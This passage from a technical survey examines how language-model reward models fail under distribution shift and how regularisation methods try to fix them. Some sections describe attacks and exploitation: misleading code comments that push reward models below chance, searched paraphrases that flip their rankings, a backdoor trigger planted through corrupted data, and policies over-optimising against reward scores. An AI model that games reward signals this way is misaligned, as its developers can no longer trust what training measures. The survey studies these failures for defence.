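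Translation tests only one fixed amount of shift, so LeVine and colleagues varied the amount by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, with a rising probability. When they damaged the summaries lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy damage, confidence caught up with the fall in accuracy, and calibration became better than on clean text. This improvement is weak reassurance, because a reward model that gives both answers a 50% chance and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless. LeVine and colleagues also point out that the original labels may no longer hold for badly scrambled text. Smaller shifts, close to the training data, are more worrying, and the translated text behaved like text with about 15% of its words disturbed.

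Even completely random prompts did less harm than the researchers expected. If a reward model's scores depend so little on the source text, they can hardly measure whether a summary is faithful to it. They probably reflect the summary's own qualities, such as fluency, which would explain why translating the prompts had so little effect. This weak dependence on the source may be specific to this model, or to summarisation, where two summaries of the same article often differ more in writing than in content.

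LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ alone, using the quantity

$$-\log\left(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\right)$$

which is high when both scores are low. If one picks a pair with translated summaries and an ordinary pair at random, the translated pair has the higher value about 73% of the time. For translated prompts the figure is 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Part of the weakness may lie in the method, because this quantity depends on the overall level of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves free.

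### Explicit and implicit reward models

A year later, Lin and colleagues compared explicit reward models, which have a scalar head, with the implicit ones that DPO produces, to see whether the form of the reward model matters. An implicit model is convenient because anyone who has run DPO already has one.

Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models, each on one of three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model on its training dataset and five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, close to a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The margins were modest, with the implicit models reported to lose 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most.

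The other datasets differ from the training set in both prompts and answers, so the researchers also tested each shift separately for one 2-billion-parameter model. To test a shift in answers, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had rated. Two versions of Llama 3 8B wrote new answers, and GPT-4 picked the winners. To test a shift in prompts, they used the Reddit and news summaries. The explicit model did better in both tests.

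The explicit model was also a better labeller in online DPO. Both policies started with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on a standard set of instructions. After two rounds, the policy trained on the explicit model's labels reached 13.9%, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the implicit model's labels. This is a result for one small policy.

The gap is odd because the two kinds of reward model can share the same language model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) first tests a popular explanation, which is that an implicit model may have a harder task because it is also a generator and has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

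Razin and colleagues chose the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, because such a route is much harder to find than to check. The implicit model ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But the implicit model failed to generate a single correct route. The researchers also proved that an implicit model can learn to separate right from wrong answers while its chance of producing a right one rises by no more than a constant factor.

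### Why synonyms compete

Their own explanation concerns tokens. Let $h(x,y)$ be the vector that an explicit model's scalar head reads, and suppose training changes only the head's weights. One training step on a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ then changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$, by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) \big\rangle$$

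Here $\eta$ is the step size, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and $g$ is a positive number that grows as the model gets the training pair more badly wrong. An answer's score rises if its vector is more like the winner's than the loser's. Language models tend to give "I agree" and "I concur" similar vectors, so raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

An implicit score comes from the probabilities of individual tokens, and at each position these must sum to one. If training makes "agree" more probable, "concur" has to give up some of its share. In Razin and colleagues' formula for the implicit model, every token of the new answer interacts with every token of the training answer through a coefficient. If both tokens occur where the model gives the same next-token probabilities $p$, the coefficient for tokens $u$ and $v$ simplifies to

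$$\rho(u,v) = \mathbb{1}[u=v] - p(u) - p(v) + \sum_w p(w)^2$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose "agree" has probability 0.5 and "concur" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over many words. The sum of squares is about 0.34. The coefficient of "agree" with itself is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.34, and that of "concur" with "agree" is −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.34 = −0.46. When "agree" appears in a winning answer, its contribution therefore raises the score of "agree" and lowers that of "concur". The losing answer contributes terms of the same form with the opposite sign, so the net effect depends on both.

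When answers are one token long and the network's vectors stay fixed, a training step changes the output weights of only the two tokens in the pair. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their relative probabilities, so their implicit scores stay tied and accuracy on them stays at exactly 0.5 however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank the same two tokens correctly if their vectors are well arranged.

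Real training also changes the vectors, so Razin and colleagues tested the idea while training every weight. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained small explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

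Larger experiments gave a more mixed picture. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three runs each:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
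| | A second mathematics dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The most striking contrast, 0.988 against 0.515, is on the second mathematics dataset. Razin and colleagues count this dataset as a change of tokens, with similar content in a different surface form, but it contains different problems and answers, not rewordings of the training set. It comes from RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every correct answer in this part of RewardBench puts its result in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading, so a reward model could score well by favouring boxed results.

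In the chat rows, which test rewording directly, the explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit ones 4.4. Both lost about a third of their lead over random guessing. The explicit models still scored higher after rewording because they started higher. The mechanism is convincing in the small experiment, but in ordinary chat data it does not make explicit models noticeably less sensitive to wording.

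Implicit models trained on chat also did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, by ten points. Razin and colleagues do not explain why. Lin and colleagues found that explicit models did better on nearly every unfamiliar dataset, but those datasets were mainly chat, web-based question answering and summaries, so the advantage may not extend much beyond that kind of text. After training on mathematics alone, neither kind of model judged chat or code better than chance.

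### Rewording a standard test

Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, studied reward models that people download. Some of these exceed 95% accuracy on RewardBench, and they suspected that the scores were high partly because the models had fit the test's quirks. They applied 28 transformations to the RewardBench pairs, all intended to preserve which response was better, and tested ten leading models from December 2024, of which seven gave a scalar score and three were generative judges.

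One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark," and the worse one lists three animals. The paraphrased prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea. The better answer becomes "Shark and dolphin," and the worse one still lists three animals. Anyone who preferred the two-animal answer before the paraphrase should still prefer it afterward.

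Other transformations add typing errors, swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, or exchange the answer formats in the mathematics pairs. The more adversarial ones add distracting text, such as code comments that disparage the correct program and praise the wrong one. These are the accuracies before and after for three of the ten models:

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | InternLM2 20B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic 70B (judge) |
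|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typing errors | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Paraphrase | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.92 → 0.82 |
| Look-alike letters | 0.90 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.53 | 0.92 → 0.59 |
| Exchanged answer formats | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.83 |
| Misleading code comments | 0.93 → 0.22 | 0.96 → 0.56 | 0.99 → 0.42 |

Replacing letters with look-alikes is the clearest test, because the text looks the same to a person but the model receives different tokens. Accuracy fell most of the way to chance. With misleading comments, eight of the ten models scored below chance, so they were relying on the comments more than the code. Larger models were little more robust than smaller ones.

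The transformations also changed the models' ranking. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so the top reward model on a leaderboard may not be the most reliable one.

The paraphrase figures call for more caution because Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. If the rewriting changed which answer was better in one pair out of 20, even a perfect reward model would score five points lower. That could explain part of a drop of 8 to 16 points, but hardly all of it.

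### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data, HelpSteer2, has human ratings, so the basic loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the rating $s$. They added a second term for the paraphrase $\tilde y$:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

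with $\alpha = 10$. Suppose people rated an answer 3.0, and the model gives it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so at this point training mostly closes the gap between the two wordings. The second term alone would be satisfied by a model that gave every answer the same score, and the first term prevents that.

The next table gives accuracy on the original and transformed RewardBench pairs, averaged over the transformations that apply to each part.

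| | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | Equal scores: original | Equal scores: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtler differences, the drop shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. Wu and colleagues correctly describe this as roughly halving the degradation, but slightly more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the new model was worse on both versions, perhaps because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

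Training on paraphrases still helped with changes that look nothing like paraphrases, such as distracting text before the question. This method also worked better than adding the paraphrases to the training set as extra examples with the same ratings. Oddly, the drop from paraphrasing itself hardly changed on Chat Hard (6.6 points before, 6.4 after). Perhaps paraphrasing blurs the small differences between the better and worse responses in those pairs, in which case no training method could recover them.

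Wu and colleagues also used the two reward models for best-of-n sampling, choosing from 64 answers to each prompt. In another test, they fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers. A judge preferred the results obtained with the equal-score reward model in up to 59% of cases.

Judges often favour longer answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The win rates in three settings, each with 100 to 250 pairs, were 58%, 57% and 52%. The standard error is 3 to 5 points, so the first two figures are suggestive and the third is indistinguishable from a tie. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, so its paraphrases had shaped one of the two reward models. It was not grading its own text here, but human readers would have been a better check.

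### Searching for a rewording that changes the winner

The paraphrases in reWordBench were not tailored to any particular reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a harsher test from 2026. The researchers found the words that most affected a reward model's score, asked GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the reward model's choice changed. They also added short approving or cautionary remarks to the answers. In one model trained on deliberately corrupted data, a hidden trigger in the prompt reversed the ranking.

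The study found flips in all four reward models it tested, including two recent ones with top results on RewardBench. It is harder to tell how common flips are. Each test pair is one that the model ranked correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0% by construction. The main results don't report how often the search for flips succeeds, and a random paraphrase would be much less likely to cause one. Still, a low rate among random paraphrases would not be very comforting, because training a policy is also a search for text that a reward model overrates.

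The researchers could often detect the altered pairs from the reward model's hidden vectors by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. On pairs about harmlessness, a classifier told paraphrased pairs from untouched ones with 51% to 56% accuracy using the original vectors and 92% to 95% using the sparse features.

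Repairing the scores was harder than detecting the problem. The more successful of two methods leaves the reward model frozen and learns a small correction from the sparse features. On the harmlessness pairs, it restored the right winner in 81% to 100% of cases with added remarks, but in only 21% to 65% of paraphrased cases. This is probably because an added remark leaves a concentrated trace, whereas a paraphrase spreads small changes over many words. The correction also turned 2% to 15% of the untouched pairs from right to wrong.

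### When the preferred answer changes

In the tests so far, the text changed but the right answer stayed the same. A reward model can also fail by still scoring the same answer highest when people want a different one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this by stating the new preference in the prompt.

For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in style, such as formality, length or technical detail. They then wrote four prompts, one to suit each answer. When the task is to define armed robbery, a prompt that requests a precise legal definition suits a terse, formal answer, and a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers suits a chatty one. The four answers stay the same, so a reward model that ranks them the same way every time must fail on most of the prompts.

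The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly. The highest accuracy at picking the right answer out of four was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. In another comparison of explicit and implicit models, a reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO policy from the same family ranked 55.4% correctly.

Zhou and Li also wrote each prompt in three wordings. The most accurate scalar model ranked the four answers identically under all three in 58% of cases. A generative judge with 235 billion parameters was about as accurate when it ranked all four answers at once, but its ranking stayed the same in only 16% of cases. Its errors therefore depend much more on how the user phrases the request.

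In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train a reward model to ignore differences in wording, while *RMGAP* tests whether it notices differences in style when the prompt calls for them. A model that has learned to treat a formal answer and its casual paraphrase as equal might do badly on *RMGAP*, but Zhou and Li did not test one trained that way. It is also uncertain how far real users would agree with the labels in *RMGAP*, because language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the items by hand.

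In practice, prompts seldom explain a change of preference. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models across datasets whose annotators had followed different guidelines. It focused on weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

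Le and colleagues split a preference dataset in two. A small model of 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from the original labels in one half and then labelled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned from those labels alone. They tested both models on the same dataset and on two others with the same broad aim. They used three datasets about helpfulness, three about harmlessness and two families of language models, which gives 24 combinations of model family, training set and unfamiliar test set.

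In Le and colleagues' full results with the plain method, the large model beat its small teacher on the unfamiliar dataset in 22 of the 24 combinations. The average gain was about 2.4 points there, against 1.2 on the familiar datasets. These results look better than the paper's title suggests. Le and colleagues stress that success on the training dataset can hide failure elsewhere, and this is right for individual combinations. One large model beat its teacher by 1.5 points on the dataset it had learned from but by only 0.5 points on another.

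Comparing these models with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original labels shows a larger problem. The plain method was only 1.0 point behind this ceiling on familiar data but 6.4 points behind on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. The other five or so come from the change of dataset, and even perfect labels on the old dataset would not remove them.

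The proposed remedy is a regularisation penalty that keeps the large model's hidden vectors close to those of a frozen copy of the original language model during training. With this penalty, the lead of a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 over its teacher rose from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and it also rose on data from the training distribution. A Qwen model with the same training and test sets still ended 2.6 points below its teacher despite the penalty.

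The study cannot show how much of the loss comes from a change in people's standards, because the prompts, answers and annotators all change from one dataset to the next. Isolating preference shift would require two groups of people to judge the same answers to the same prompts under different guidelines.

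## Comparisons of training methods: contrastive losses, regularisation and frozen features

The Bradley–Terry loss trains the network to rank the training pairs correctly, but it does not constrain how the network represents a text, how large the scores grow, or how much of its earlier knowledge the network keeps. Most of the methods below constrain at least one of these. They are usually compared with a standard reward model trained on the same data, which makes it easier to attribute a gain to the method.

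### A contrastive term next to the ranking loss

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, plotted a reward model's hidden vectors in two dimensions and found that those of chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily. They took this as a sign that the model missed subtle differences, and added a contrastive loss to separate the vectors. CARP's contrastive loss matched stories with critiques and needed no rankings, whereas this one supplements the ranking loss:

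$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The version that worked best comes from SimCSE, a method for learning sentence vectors. The reward model reads each text twice with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time, so the same text gives two slightly different vectors, $h_i$ and $h_i'$. The loss for text $i$ in a batch is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_i')/t}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_j')/t}}$$

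where $t$ is a temperature. The loss is small when the two readings of a text resemble each other more than they resemble any other text.

A reward model can score two answers very differently even when their vectors are similar, so the overlap between chosen and rejected answers may matter less than it seems. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a head with the weights (0, 1) scores them 1 and −1 and gives the first answer an 88% chance of being preferred. The SimCSE loss also ignores the preference labels, so it pushes a chosen answer away from other chosen answers as well as from rejected ones. If it helps, it may do so by keeping the vectors varied in general.

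Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the idea by training policies with PPO and no KL penalty. Rewards rose more steadily with the contrastive reward models, and GPT-4 judged the resulting answers slightly better for helpfulness and harmlessness. Steady reward is weak evidence, because a reward model's score can also climb steadily while a policy exploits it. GPT-4's verdicts are more relevant, but the gains were small, and neither result measures accuracy on unfamiliar text. ("Contrastive rewards", which subtract a baseline answer's score during reinforcement learning, are a different idea and leave the reward model itself unchanged.)

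### Vectors that anticipate the end of an answer

At Scale AI, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, built the preference labels into the contrastive term. For each training pair, they pick two random tokens from the chosen answer, an earlier one $i$ and a later one $j$, whose vectors should be similar. They then pick a token $m$ from the chosen answer and a token $n$ from the rejected one, whose vectors should differ. Written so that training minimises it, the added term is

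$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}} = -\log \sigma\big(\cos(h^w_i, h^w_j)\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(\cos(h^w_m, h^l_n))\big)$$

where $h^w$ and $h^l$ are vectors from the chosen and rejected answers. If both cosines are 0.9, the first part is 0.34 and the second is 1.24, so training works mainly on separating the two answers. A cosine cannot leave the range from −1 to 1, so neither part can fall below 0.31.

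A standard reward model computes its loss only from the score at the last token. The added contrastive loss also trains the vectors of tokens in the middle of an answer, so that they resemble the vector at the end of a good answer if the text is heading towards one. The idea comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a network estimates whether an action leads towards a chosen goal.

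Nath and colleagues trained two reward models with 7 billion parameters on correct and incorrect solutions to problems from two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This probability rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on test problems from the same collections, and by 0.04 on average on five other collections. Those five also contain mathematics problems, so the shift is fairly mild. On chat, the accuracy of a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data rose from 68.2% to 70.5% on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

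They then used the mathematics reward models in PPO. The table gives the policy's accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs.

| Test problems | Before PPO | Standard reward model | Goal-conditioned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
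| SVAMP | 79.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The average gain over the standard reward model, weighted by collection size, was 1.7 points. Training against the standard model lowered the policy's accuracy on three of the five unfamiliar collections, while training against the goal-conditioned model lowered it on none. DPO did about as well as the new method on GSM8K and MATH but lowered the policy's accuracy on all five unfamiliar collections. The largest gain, on algebra222, amounts to about 11 of 222 problems. These results are good evidence of an effect on downstream quality, because a program can check mathematical answers without relying on a judge that might share the reward model's biases.

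Nath and colleagues also found uses for the vectors on their own. They averaged the vectors of all preferred solutions in the training data to get a "goal", then discarded any generated solution whose vector had a negative cosine similarity with it. Taking the most common answer among 50 solutions to each MATH problem gave 55.6% accuracy, and filtering the solutions before the vote raised this to 59.6%. They steered Llama 3 8B in a similar way, towards the average vector of 20 highly rated chat answers. GPT-4 preferred the results to those of a model fine-tuned on the same 20 answers in 54.8% of cases for helpfulness and 60.8% for complexity. That comparison did not include a standard reward model, so we can't tell from it how much the contrastive term added.

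As a side effect, the method can give an unfinished answer a high score if it is heading in a good direction, which could matter in reinforcement learning. Nath and colleagues note that this would be undesirable in creative writing, where an incomplete story should score low.

### Keeping the language model's own head

Preference training may also damage what the language model already knew. The reward head starts with random weights, so the first corrections that pass back through it are partly arbitrary and can distort useful features, as a theorem about fine-tuning predicts. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the original text-predicting head next to the reward head. Both heads read the same hidden vectors, and the loss of their generalizable reward model (GRM) combines the two tasks:

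$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the text-predicting head gives the chosen answer. The default settings are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If a chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, $\log \pi$ is −200 and the text loss is 20. After weighting, the text loss adds 0.2 to the total, while a ranking loss of 0.6 adds 0.59.

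Yang and colleagues also derive this kind of loss by training the reward model against the policy that would best exploit it. That policy is the exponentially tilted starting model, and substituting its formula gives a DPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of the chosen answers. Because the derivation assumes that chosen answers score zero on average, and the finished method replaces the exploiting policy with a separate head, the derivation motivates the loss but does not guarantee protection. In practice, the text loss above did as well as versions based on DPO when data were plentiful and better when they were scarce.

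The main comparison used Gemma 2B, a small language model. "Fine-tuned" in the table means standard training with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the frozen model, training changes only a new head. All figures are static accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
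| | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model was 3.9 points behind the fine-tuned one on familiar data but 3.7 points ahead on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By 40,000 pairs, the fine-tuned model had overtaken it on HHH-Alignment. The frozen model gained almost nothing from 50 times as much data, presumably because its head can only use what the existing features contain.

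The smallest comparison gives only weak evidence that freezing helps. HHH-Alignment has about 220 pairs, so the 3.7-point advantage amounts to roughly eight of them. The two models were level on MT-Bench, which consists of human choices between chatbot answers. Freezing everything below the head is also more restrictive than prompt tuning, because a soft prompt changes the hidden vectors even though the weights stay fixed.

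GRM scored highest in every column, and its lead over the fine-tuned model was largest on HHH-Alignment. On RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 40,000 pairs raised the average score from 68.2% to 78.3%. About six of those ten points came from the reasoning section, and Wu and colleagues found that a model can solve part of that section by recognising the answer format. With 400,000 training pairs, the gain was 3.2 points.

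Yang and colleagues used a larger reward model as the reference evaluator in their downstream tests. It labelled the 20,000 pairs used to train the competing reward models and later scored the generated text. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, the answers chosen by the 7-billion-parameter GRM improved by 1.5 points on the evaluator's scale, compared with 0.5 for the standard model. In PPO with the standard models, the evaluator's score began to fall early while the reward models' own scores kept rising, which is over-optimisation. With GRM, both scores rose. GRM also held up when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels.

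These PPO runs had no KL penalty, which makes them a hard test of the reward models, but the gap might be smaller with the usual penalty. The evaluator and the 7-billion-parameter reward models it tested were all Mistral 7B models, so the evaluator may have shared some of their errors.

### Scores that sum to zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, focus on the size of the scores. A scalar head with weights $w$ computes

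$$r(x,y) = \lVert w \rVert \cdot \lVert h(x,y) \rVert \cdot \cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the head's weights and the hidden vector $h$. The ranking loss always falls a little further if the gap between two scores grows. In their experiments the length of $w$ stayed near 1, so the hidden vectors had to provide the larger gaps, and the lengths of these vectors became more and more uneven. Hong and colleagues argue that this causes "over-optimisation" of the reward model. By this they mean overfitting, in which accuracy rises on familiar data but stalls or falls elsewhere.

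Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), penalises the squared average of all the scores in a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w}) + r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\right)^2$$

They explain that the penalty reins in outliers, and they print a gradient in which the correction to each answer is proportional to its own score. Differentiating the formula gives the batch average in that place, so every answer gets the same push. A batch with the scores 10, 8, −8 and −10 has no penalty at all, while one with the scores 2, 1, 2 and 1 does. If $s$ is the average of the two scores in a pair, the expected penalty over random batches is

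$$\big(\mathbb{E}[s]\big)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

The penalty therefore limits the overall level of the scores and, much more weakly, differences in level between prompts. Bradley–Terry training leaves these levels free. The penalty does not constrain the gap between the two scores in a pair.

The hidden vectors did become more even in length with BSR, so the penalty seems to work, but less directly than the paper's explanation implies. One alternative loss pushes chosen answers above zero and rejected ones below, which also fixes the level of the scores but encourages larger ones, and it did worse than standard training. A second, which divides out the size of the scores, did worse still.

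Hong and colleagues used answers from 17 language models to the same set of prompts, and tested reward models in four situations. The reward models had to rank further answers by those language models, their answers to new prompts, answers by four new models, or answers by new models to new prompts. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied all the labels. The paper reports rank correlations for three of the tests, which are converted in the table to the share of pairs ranked correctly, assuming no ties.

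| | Familiar | New prompts | New models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, standard | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BSR | 81.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, standard | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, BSR | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.1% | 77.9% |

These reward models scored almost as well on new prompts, but about six points lower on answers from new models. LeVine and colleagues' translation test showed a similar pattern. BSR recovered 0.7 points for the Llama model and 0.1 for the Qwen model. Hong and colleagues report that the benefit grows with model size.

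The headline gain of more than 5% comes from RM-Bench, which compares right and wrong answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in its Hard comparisons, and the right answer does in its Easy ones. The strongest penalty raised accuracy on Hard from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on Easy from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving overall accuracy at about 70%. This pattern would be expected if the reward model favoured elaborate answers less but was no better at judging content. That change is still useful if a policy would otherwise learn to pad its answers. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that accuracy on Hard is the best predictor of downstream quality.

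The generated text fits this interpretation. Using a weaker penalty, which gave a Hard accuracy of 52.1%, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The answers were 40% shorter than the starting model's and 39% shorter than those of a policy trained with a standard reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, compared with 8.41%. The reported 7% increase is relative, and the difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the standard error of about one point expected with 805 test prompts.

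The reduction in answer length is much clearer than the increase in win rate, although the standard reward model in this comparison was a published one trained by another team. In an earlier, smaller experiment, ArmoRM's scores for the policy's text stopped rising halfway through training with the standard reward model but kept rising with BSR. RLOO compares answers to the same prompt, so a shift that affects their scores equally cancels out. Any benefit must therefore come from changes in how the reward model ranks the answers and how far apart it scores them.

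The technique may not transfer to every reward model. *BaseReward* (2025) tried a related penalty, on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, with a reward model that judges answers about images as well as text, but its default recipe uses no regularisation loss.

### Probes on a frozen model

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, returned to frozen features with much richer training data. They first trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as ordinary scalar reward models, using LoRA and 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze the result and trained five linear probes, which are small heads that read a score from the hidden vectors. The probes judge accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Each computes

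$$s_k = 1 + 4\,\sigma(w_k \cdot z + b_k)$$

where $z$ combines hidden vectors from six layers, and the final reward is the average of the five scores. The targets come from two larger language models, which graded 18,800 answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric of 25 criteria. The loss grows with the distance between a probe's score and the average of the two grades. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probes have about 154,000 trainable numbers, somewhat more than the soft prompt that Janusko and colleagues' settings give for Llama 3.1 8B.

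The researchers tested several versions on four sets of preference pairs. These are the average scores:

| Version | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, then frozen, five probes | 66.02% | 68.06% |
| Tuned, then frozen, one probe | 65.85% | 66.98% |
| Never tuned, five probes | 64.68% | 66.00% |
| Tuned scalar model, no probes | 61.25% | 62.46% |

Probes on a model that was not trained on preference pairs beat the tuned scalar model by about 3.5 points. This seems to contradict the GRM comparison, where the frozen model fell well behind once data were plentiful. The labels probably explain the difference. The head that Yang and colleagues trained on the frozen model learned only which of two answers won, while these probes learned detailed grades from much stronger models. A single probe trained on the average grade keeps most of the gain, so the five separate criteria are not the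 main reason for it. The comparison lacks the obvious control, a scalar model trained on the same grades.

The 8-billion-parameter version did especially well on 1,000 pairs from educational applications that teachers had labelled, scoring 64.4% compared with 56.5% for Skywork-Reward 8B, the best published scalar model in the study. Skywork-Reward 8B scored higher on RewardBench 2, with 71.5% compared with 69.5%.

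The separate scores can help a developer see why an answer lost a comparison. When the researchers damaged one quality at a time in 200 answers, the score for that quality always had the largest average drop. The qualities overlap, though, and damaging clarity lowered the compliance score almost as much as the clarity score. The experiments measure only ranking and speed, so they don't show whether a policy could exploit the probes. No score can exceed 5, which limits how much a policy could gain from any one answer.

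### Training on a reward model's own errors

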